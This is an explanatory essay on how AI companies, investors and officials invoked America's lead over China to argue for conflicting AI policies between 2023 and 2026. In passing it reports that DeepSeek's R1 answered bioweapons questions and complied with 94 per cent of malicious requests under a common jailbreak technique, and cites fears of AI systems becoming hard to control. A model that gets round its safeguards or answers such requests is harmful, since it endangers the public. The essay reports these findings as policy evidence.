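# How AI companies and policy advocates have used America's lead over China to argue for opposite policies, 2023 to 2026

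## The argument and where it came from

The China-lead argument is that the government should adopt a given policy because the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence and the policy would protect or widen the American lead. Since 2023, AI companies, chip makers, investors, politicians and people worried about catastrophic risks from AI have all made this argument, often to support conflicting demands. They have used it to call both for banning and for permitting the sale of advanced chips to China, and both for stricter security at AI companies and for fewer rules of any kind. The argument draws on the race framing, a broader way of talking that describes AI development as a contest between the US and China that one side will win.

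### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out step by step, the argument runs:

1. The United States leads China in AI, but only narrowly.
2. Keeping that lead matters a great deal.
3. Policy X protects or widens the lead.

Therefore the United States should adopt policy X.

The first premise has to be that America is ahead of China but only by a small margin. No single policy would matter much if the lead were huge, and there would be nothing to protect without one. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) put China about a year behind based on public benchmarks, which is roughly the kind of gap the argument requires.

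Werner criticises the race framing but fairly explains why AI companies and their investors think the lead matters. They argue that whoever leads in AI will control information, economic development and scientific research. Because AI capabilities compound, they say, the leader's advantage could grow until no rival can catch up, and the shift in world power might be permanent. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more specific. He said that if China led, it would force foreign companies to hand over user data, find new ways of spying on its own citizens and build new cyberweapons. Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage, but still favours international cooperation. Fully accepting the second premise therefore doesn't commit a person to any particular policy.

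Most of the disputes therefore depend on the third premise, and the clearest example is the dispute over chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes both positions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants tighter limits on chip sales because he thinks China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs the chips, calls such limits "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both accept that America should be ahead, but they disagree about whether a Chinese company running on Nvidia chips adds to the American lead or reduces it. That is a factual question about chips, money and Chinese industry, and stressing the importance of winning doesn't answer it.

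People also agree on the second premise a little less than they seem to, because "lead" can mean different things. For many in the Biden administration, it meant being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any mental work a person can. If the first country to get there gains lasting dominance, then restricting China's access to chips makes sense. David Sacks, formerly the Trump White House's lead adviser on AI, meant something closer to market share, a world that "runs on the American technology stack". As Transformer points out, the case for cutting off chips weakens a good deal if AGI is not close. A policy might widen the lead in one sense and narrow it in the other, so two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about the third premise without either getting the facts wrong.

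The argument also has a logical gap, because a policy could preserve a week of the lead and still do far more harm than that week is worth, whether to safety, finances or somebody's rights. Anyone who defends a policy this way has to say how large the gain is and what else the policy does.

### Terms

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In these debates, they mainly cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. People who favour exports over controls use the term "American stack" for the US chips, software and models they want the rest of the world to build on.

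A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Weight security means measures to stop spies or insiders from stealing the weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A rival can also learn from a model without having its weights, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

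The remaining terms are legal and political. SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Federal preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. One such proposal was a moratorium that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years. Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without permission, and AI companies invoke it to defend training on books, articles and pictures. The AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. Before publishing it, the administration took public comments until March 2025, and companies used theirs to tie their requests to the contest with China.

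### From China's plan to the chip controls, 2017 to 2022

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) made it available in English within days. The plan called for China to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, to have some world-leading AI technologies by 2025, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

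Much of the document is less confident than that. It acknowledges that China still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things, and had far too few top researchers. It also sets a schedule for regulation, with the first ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, and the beginnings of a body of AI law and a capacity for security assessment by 2025. People in Washington mainly remembered the 2030 goal. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the year the document was published, and cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS that compared the moment to the space race.

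Technology companies soon began using this fear in policy arguments. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before two Senate committees after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million users. According to the official Senate record, Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which changes in the law would help and which would not. Zuckerberg offered three principles: simple explanations of how companies use data, complete control for users, and room for innovation. His example for the third was face recognition. He said companies should get special consent for it, but American firms must still be free to innovate "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". That remark contains nearly the whole China-lead argument, which Zuckerberg used to support light privacy regulation.

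Zuckerberg had come prepared to make the same point about antitrust. A news photographer captured his notes, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes their claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". The institute traced this argument through the next few years. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling a set of antitrust bills a threat to national security. Twelve former senior defence officials made a similar case in a letter, and *Politico* then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. In 2022 an official of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill.

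These arguments relied on the claim that Chinese companies faced no such rules at home, which was already false. In those years, China was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own antitrust law and expanding its data protection law. The Biden administration also rejected the arguments' conclusion, stating in its July 2021 executive order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

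By then the idea had official backing from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 members set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its final report of 2021, the commission said that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commissioners called China "an AI peer" that was already ahead in some applications and could become the leading AI power within a decade. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine sceptical of American military policy, quotes their forecast that without action the United States "will likely lose its leadership position in AI to China".

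The commission, led by a former head of Google, mostly recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI firms, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. But it also described the concentration of the AI industry in a few large firms as a threat to American competitiveness. That same year, the trade group used American leadership to argue against breaking up the big companies.

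In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces much of the preparatory work to a few people who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. Before the controls, people who used the argument had mostly wanted to fend off rules or raise spending so that America would go faster. The controls extended the argument to policies that would widen the lead by slowing China. High-end chips, which China's planners had listed among the country's weaknesses in 2017, were the obvious target.

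### The argument reaches generative AI, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and by the spring of 2023 Congress was debating whether to regulate AI at all. Altman favoured licences for systems above a certain level of capability. In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) published the best-known statement of the opposite view, *Why AI Will Save the World*. The essay addressed five fears: that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen dismissed the first four. He accepted that the fifth was real but argued that existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. Fortune (2023) contrasted the essay with Altman's licensing proposal and noted that Andreessen ended by pitting the West against China.

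Andreessen wrote in the essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance." He argued that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling China's population and means to spread that model abroad through its 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. His answer came from Ronald Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." He said that large companies and startups should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers.

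The essay argues at length for the second premise but offers little support for the third. It doesn't say which safety rule would slow American companies, or by how much. Its call for American dominance is also hard to reconcile with a passage a few pages earlier, where Andreessen called AI "like air", just mathematics and code that anybody can learn from free courses and nobody can contain. Open-source models that spread freely will also spread to China. The two positions are consistent only if dominance means that everyone uses American products. That seems to be what he meant, since he looked forward to American and Western AI dominating "ultimately inside China itself". Andreessen also had money at stake, as a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

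A month later Andreessen described on a podcast how well the argument worked, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*. Andreessen said he could have two different conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington. One was about a government that hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them. Once China came up, the conversation turned to how American AI companies needed to succeed. Andreessen was describing his own lobbying, so his account deserves some skepticism. But Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who distrusts the race framing, told Transformer much the same: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

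### Six Senate hearings

Better evidence of how the argument travelled comes from the Senate's own hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. They dealt in turn with rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, the future of journalism, election deepfakes, and the views of former industry insiders. Leach counts 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. (One passage of the paper speaks of ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but its appendix lists 21 names.)

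Leach used thematic analysis to find which understandings of AI the participants shared. After sorting the witnesses by the interest they represented, Leach went through the testimony statement by statement, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them under broad themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three understandings, which senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values and interests, a belief Leach calls AI nationalism.

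Among the company witnesses, William Dally of Nvidia came closest to the China-lead argument, urging senators to weigh national security and the abuse of technology "against preserving the U.S. lead". His wording treats national security and the lead as competing goals, which is odd if the lead matters because of national security. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation and contrasted it with America's historically market-driven approach. Among the senators, Chris Coons of Delaware worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the core values of the Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthens open markets, open societies and democracy. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota spoke of an "American way of putting things in place".

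The study shows that both sides of the conversation used the theme, but not how common it was, because Leach gives representative quotations and no counts. Leach also applies the label broadly. It covers a plea by Christina Montgomery of IBM for "precision regulation" and one by Altman for sparing small companies and open-source models, though neither quotation mentions China. Coons was explaining why the contest matters, which is the second premise, and attached no policy to it.

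Leach finds the industry's testimony as a whole contradictory because it describes AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that any but the lightest rules would stall it. Competition with China mostly resolves the contradiction. A company can then say that AI will arrive whatever Congress does, but that American rules affect which country builds it. That position is coherent, but it depends on the third premise, and none of the testimony Leach quotes includes an estimate of how far any rule would set American companies back.

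## What companies asked the White House for in 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into a national AI plan. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, said the goal was to find the actions needed "to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" while keeping needless burdens off private companies. Comments closed on 15 March, and the office posted 10,068 of them.

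These filings are easy to compare because the companies answered the same question at about the same time, and the government had already set the goal of keeping America's lead. The companies only had to connect their requests to that goal, and they had a fair idea of which arguments would be welcome. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a newsletter column comparing the filings, quoted Vice President JD Vance's remark in February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic talks about safety more than its rivals do, but its filing used the word only in names, such as that of the government's AI Safety Institute. The filings are therefore better evidence of which demands each company thought the China-lead argument could support than of what it believed.

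### Five uses of DeepSeek's R1

Many of the filings based arguments on R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. In an interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, called the release a "Sputnik moment". He said the United States could not have a national strategy for competing in AI if companies faced different laws in every state.

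OpenAI made a similar argument at greater length. In its filing, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, said R1 was noteworthy less for its abilities ("at best on par with several US models") than for showing that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Lehane then listed four strategic advantages that China had. The Chinese government could marshal resources quickly, and it could spread Chinese models through Belt and Road, its programme of infrastructure loans. The other two advantages came from Western law. US state AI laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, and copyright limits would deny American developers data that their Chinese rivals would use anyway. So OpenAI asked for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and for protection of its right to train on copyrighted work.

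R1 is good evidence for the first premise of the China-lead argument, that the lead is narrow. It is much weaker evidence for the third, that these policies would protect the lead. The 781 bills were only proposals. Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems was not due to take effect until 2026, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which Lehane still named as the kind of law Washington should override. American developers were also training on copyrighted work while the courts considered whether this was legal. So neither state rules on frontier models nor a loss of fair use can explain why the lead had narrowed by January 2025. OpenAI could reply that a narrow lead leaves less room for future mistakes. That is reasonable, but the reply depends on how much each mistake would reduce the lead, and Lehane gave no estimate.

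Anthropic (2025), which filed a week before OpenAI, treated R1 as a safety problem. It said the model had no abilities that directly threatened national security, but in Anthropic's early tests R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious. Anthropic concluded that the federal government should be able to quickly test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, give it secure computing facilities and build a team of specialists in AI and national security. It also said that if testing found evidence of critical risks, the law should require developers like Anthropic to test for them.

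In the filing, Anthropic didn't say how many questions it asked R1 or how useful the answers were, and a model that is willing to answer may still be of little help. But Anthropic also reported that its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of bioweapons development. If one company's models were becoming more capable and another company would release a model that rarely refused, a model that was both dangerously capable and willing to answer might soon appear. Government testing could provide some warning, although an open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

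This case for testing hardly depends on the race with China, since it would be just as strong if China were ten years behind or if R1 had come from France. Anthropic tied it to the race by adding that government awareness was imperative "particularly as China advances its efforts" in AI with military uses. Platformer compared the approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

OpenAI and Anthropic also described the race with China differently to the administration. Anthropic said that chip restrictions had "effectively constrained" America's rivals from making significant advances in AI. A week later, OpenAI pointed to a Chinese model, R1, that matched several American ones. Both could be right if the controls had slowed China without stopping it, but Anthropic didn't discuss what R1 implied for its claim.

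Meta used DeepSeek to defend open-weight models like its own Llama. It told the administration that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", and that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. It also observed that OpenAI and Meta had both been lobbying for these policies before anyone had heard of DeepSeek. (The column's writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

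Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) cited DeepSeek's R1 in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* as evidence that neglecting competitiveness "may slow American AI development and allow other nations to catch up". They wanted the federal government, not the states, to regulate AI models, and they wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI without restricting how developers build it. They were particularly concerned about startups, some of which have no lawyer on staff.

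Unlike the other big developers, Google did not mention DeepSeek in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), and said only that America's lead was "not assured". It still asked for much of what OpenAI wanted, which suggests that DeepSeek's R1 model was not essential to the case for those policies.

The News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, used DeepSeek to argue for copyright protection. Its filing cited OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had built its models by distilling OpenAI's outputs, and argued that AI companies also need intellectual property law when foreign firms take their work. The Alliance added that respect for intellectual property is one of the things that distinguish America from China, so it would make little sense to try to win by copying Chinese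 practice.

### The demands compared

Microsoft's and Meta's positions are known partly through the press. PYMNTS summarised both in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best to thwart China* (Meyer, 2025) described what Microsoft wanted on chips.

| | Chip controls | Weight security | Testing of models | State laws | Copyright | Energy |
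|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep strict controls on China and perhaps extend them; end caps for friendly countries | Security rules for data centres abroad; light export controls on weights, if any | Voluntary, through one federal office | Override state rules on frontier model security for companies that take part | Protect training as fair use | Faster permits, new transmission lines, public finance |
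| Anthropic | Tighten: add Nvidia's H20 and act against smuggling | Federal security standards, shared intelligence, export limits on some weights | Build federal capacity; require tests if evidence of critical risk appears | No request | No request | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027; faster permits |
| Google | "Balanced" controls that spare US cloud firms | Joint research on data centre and chip security | Voluntary, and by the developer's home government | Override laws on frontier models | Preserve fair use and data-mining exceptions | Transmission and permitting reform |
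| Microsoft | More countries free of caps; better enforcement | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported; open up publicly funded data | Modernise the grid; permit data centres |
| Meta | None reported | No export controls on open weights | None reported | Warns that fragmented rules raise costs | Executive order declaring training fair use | None reported |
| Andreessen Horowitz | None in its summary | None in its summary; support open-source models | No burdensome rules on model development | Federal lead on models; states police harmful conduct | Clarify that current law protects training | None in its summary |
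| News/Media Alliance | No request | No request | No request; disclose what goes into training | No request | Keep current law; negotiate licences | No request |

OpenAI and Anthropic were closer on chips than their reputations might suggest. Anthropic wanted to stop sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within existing limits. OpenAI didn't name the H20, but it suggested extending the controls to chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL training". Inference means running a finished model, and RL (reinforcement learning) means training one by rewarding good results. Both involve generating text, which Anthropic said the H20 was especially good at.

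The companies disagreed more about other countries than about China. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued its AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Fewer than 20 countries were in the top tier and could import American AI chips without a cap, while most others faced caps. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier because they hoped the world would build on American technology. Google objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted a tighter rule. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic thought smugglers might exploit this.

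All three companies could claim to be protecting America's lead. OpenAI and Microsoft considered market share as well as capability, while Anthropic gave more weight to the chance that exported chips would end up in China. Outside the industry, some doubted that export controls worked at all. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the controls hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", according to Just Security, a national security law journal that reviewed the filings.

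The developers mostly agreed on energy. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by then. It warned that without the power, American companies might train models abroad, where foreign governments could get access to the weights. OpenAI proposed a transmission programme as ambitious as the interstate highways, and exemptions from federal environmental review. Google cited a projection that data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power for AI in 2026 than in 2024. Energy policy affects America's lead fairly directly, because companies need electricity to run their chips.

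Other requests were less directly connected to competition with China. Google asked the government to preserve a procedure for challenging patents, arguing that foreign companies could use wrongly granted patents to block American AI. It noted that the number of US patents granted to Chinese applicants had grown by more than 30 per cent in a year. Google had good commercial reasons to want the procedure regardless of China's patents.

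PYMNTS reports that Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which are well outside the AI race, also asked the White House to override state laws. In its summaries, their reasons were that rules are inconsistent and that existing laws already cover most of the risks, which are common complaints from companies operating in many states. Those reasons might justify a single national standard, but they don't show that the American lead depends on one.

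### What the Action Plan took from the filings

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement by Trump that America must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and its introduction begins with a race for global dominance in AI. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

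The White House gave the industry most of what it wanted on energy, promising faster permits for data centres and power. OpenAI welcomed the plan and soon asked for more. In a letter that October, OpenAI (2025) called electricity "a strategic asset" that underpinned America's advantage in AI.

Meta also did well. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy in a database of AI policy documents, shows that the White House adopted much of the case for open models. The White House said these models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that the decision to release one was "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan would give startups and academics better access to computing power, which Andreessen Horowitz had also requested. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the plan "incredibly important", according to Fox Business' *America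 'going to win' AI race against China*.

The White House was more cautious about state laws than OpenAI or Google had hoped. It said AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state rules interfered with its own work. But the White House also said Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that didn't unduly restrict innovation. This put financial pressure on the states but left their laws in force. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for one, as described in Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

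Anthropic's request for government testing fared better. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, remained responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The White House also wanted CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which was a different concern from the one Anthropic had raised about R1. The White House also backed research into how models work internally and how to control them, with a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

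Several security measures also resemble Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic had asked the government to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority, and the White House told intelligence agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Anthropic had also wanted channels for sharing threat intelligence, similar to those used to protect critical infrastructure, and the plan included a centre for sharing information about AI threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

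The White House agreed with Anthropic that denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries was a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". It proposed checking the location of advanced chips to catch smuggling, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. But the administration had just reversed its position on the H20, which Anthropic had named as a chip to restrict, and decided to allow its sale to China.

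The plan's sections on regulation, open models and scientific data don't mention copyright, though a measure on training would most naturally belong there. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for help with copyright. The News/Media Alliance didn't get the support for licensing it wanted either, but it had also argued that novel questions about AI training were "best left to the courts", which will decide them if the administration doesn't act. According to Jones Day, the White House explicitly favored leaving fair use to the courts in its March 2026 proposals to Congress.

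It is hard to know how much the filings influenced any of this. Trump had made energy a priority from the first day, and the administration had promised fewer burdens in its request for comments, before any company replied. Platformer predicted in March that the technology companies would get "much of what they asked for", and they did on energy and open models. But OpenAI had used R1 mainly to argue for relief from state laws and copyright limits, and the July plan met only the first request, and only in part. This was partly because the White House couldn't override state law by itself. It had more freedom to act on fair use, where Meta had asked for an executive order, but didn't do so in the plan.

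### Anthropic's response

Anthropic published its response the day the plan came out. It said many of the recommendations reflected its March filing and praised the measures on energy, government use of AI, testing and research, but it wanted more on transparency. In March it had suggested that the government "encourage" companies to share information about how they develop and test models. Now it said that the leading developers should have to meet basic standards for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and that the public should be able to verify that they did.

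Anthropic also took a position on state AI laws, which it had not addressed in March. It shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of overly prescriptive rules and preferred a single national standard. But it opposed blocking state laws if the federal government did not act, and called a proposed ten-year moratorium on them "too blunt an instrument".

Anthropic objected most sharply to the H20 decision. It quoted the plan's sentence about denying computing power to adversaries, strongly agreed with it, and said that selling the H20 would ease China's shortage of AI chips. It also did not expect the sales to keep China dependent on American technology, because it believed the Communist Party would keep pursuing self-reliance either way.

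## The case for denying China chips and model weights

Anthropic's objection to the H20 sales came out of an argument that its chief executive and a few others had been making since 2024. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, and the United States and its allies make the best chips. If they keep those chips from China, Chinese developers will fall behind, and American ones can spend some of the time they gain on safety. But a finished model is a file, and unless American companies can stop spies from copying it, China will get a frontier model without needing the chips to train one.

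### Why chips matter so much

Amodei set out the chip argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He started from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at a wide range of mental tasks as developers use more compute to train them. In his hypothetical example, a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Each 20-point gain requires ten times the spending, so a developer that can't get more chips soon stops improving this way.

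DeepSeek seemed to have disproved the argument for denying China chips by coming close to the American models for a reported $6 million. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that training costs always fall, and guessed that the cost of reaching a given level was dropping about fourfold a year. He also thought V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, was weaker than American models developed a year earlier, by a margin he estimated would halve the training cost. Together, these made one-eighth of the American cost normal. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on its own comparable model, which puts DeepSeek on the trend or slightly behind it. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many.

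He also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. Companies put the savings into a better model, so once everyone has copied DeepSeek's methods, the company with the most chips still leads. This assumes that both sides find and adopt such methods about equally fast. Some observers worry that a shortage of chips will make Chinese engineers better at saving compute. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) answers that finding efficient methods takes many experiments, which also require compute. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much of the chip advantage better engineering could offset.

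Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China didn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and America and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

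That claim is true only if China can't make enough good chips itself, and one of the best-known supporters of the controls had doubts about this. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he estimated that the performance per dollar of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse than that of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thought China had a reasonable chance of making such chips in large numbers within a few years. He expected electricity to be the hardest thing to get by then, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

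So far, China's problem has been making enough chips. Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projected that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These are only projections, and Anthropic supports export controls, but they suggest that Aschenbrenner was right about the quality of Chinese chips but overestimated how many Chinese factories could make.

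Smuggling is another way around the controls. Amodei argued that a smuggler might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips are hard to move in secret. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which is above Amodei's first figure but well below his second. Renting is a bigger problem for his argument. According to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cited, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This didn't require smuggling, because the controls at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

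### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner argued most explicitly that a lead would help with safety. He expected AI systems to eventually take over AI research and improve so quickly that developers would struggle to keep them under control. A careful developer might then need to pause for six months, or move much of its compute from making the system more capable to making it safe. He thought nobody would dare do either with a two-month lead over China, but that with a two-year lead America could "cash in" part of it and still be ahead.

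He had little hope for a treaty before then. If a few months' advantage could decide who dominates the world, each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. So he wanted America to win a clear lead first and then offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems.

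In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei described a similar plan and called it an "entente strategy", a name he credited to a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei called these the stick and the carrot, and compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, he argued, even the coalition's worst enemies would be better off if they stopped competing. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's own security interests.

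In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that members of the coalition share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and refuse to use AI for repression. Any country that met these standards could join, and ideally the whole world would.

Altman made a looser version of the case in July 2024, when he wrote in the *Washington Post* that a coalition led by the United States had to make sure democratic AI prevailed over authoritarian AI. Axios (2024) quoted his four requests: better security for model weights and training data, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and a new international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He asked for "clarity" about export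 controls but did not ask for tighter ones. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the Center for AI Policy agreed with him about security and export controls but found his proposals inadequate and wanted Congress to require that AI be safe.

The group had identified a weak point in the position, which is that a lead makes it possible to slow down but doesn't ensure that anyone will. A two-year lead over China gives OpenAI no reason to wait if Anthropic is two months behind. Amodei's unipolar world also depends on using the lead to build still better AI, and time spent on safety would reduce the time available for that. A long enough lead would leave time for both, as in Aschenbrenner's example of pausing for six months out of 24. But if the leading country's companies all continue at full speed, the chip controls will have increased the lead without improving safety.

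In May 2026, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models were close behind, companies would rush out products without proper tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also pointed out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. When tested with a common technique for getting round safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models had weaker safeguards, but they don't show that American developers become more careful when they are further ahead.

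In his June essay, Amodei called for a law requiring outside testing of the largest models and allowing the government to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. Every American developer would then have to use some of the lead over China for testing, so none would lose ground to the others by being careful. Without such a law, the safety benefit of the lead depends on competitors voluntarily restraining themselves.

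### The H20 and the smuggling rules

With the chip proposals in its March 2025 filing, Anthropic tried to make the controls work as Amodei had described. The filing addressed the H20 first because of the chip's memory. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, along with stored information about the text so far. The size and speed of the memory therefore often matter more than how fast the chip can calculate. The export rules at the time mainly limited calculation speed, so Nvidia could comply with them and still give the H20 plenty of memory.

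The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But by 2025 developers were also relying heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at each problem. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation, and the H20 excelled at it. Anthropic therefore considered the H20 a loophole, because America still allowed China to buy it and it suited the kind of training that was then producing the fastest progress.

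Anthropic also wanted the United States to make formal agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Such a country would have to align its export controls with America's, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips in total, so chips smuggled from one data centre of this size could have supplied another company like DeepSeek.

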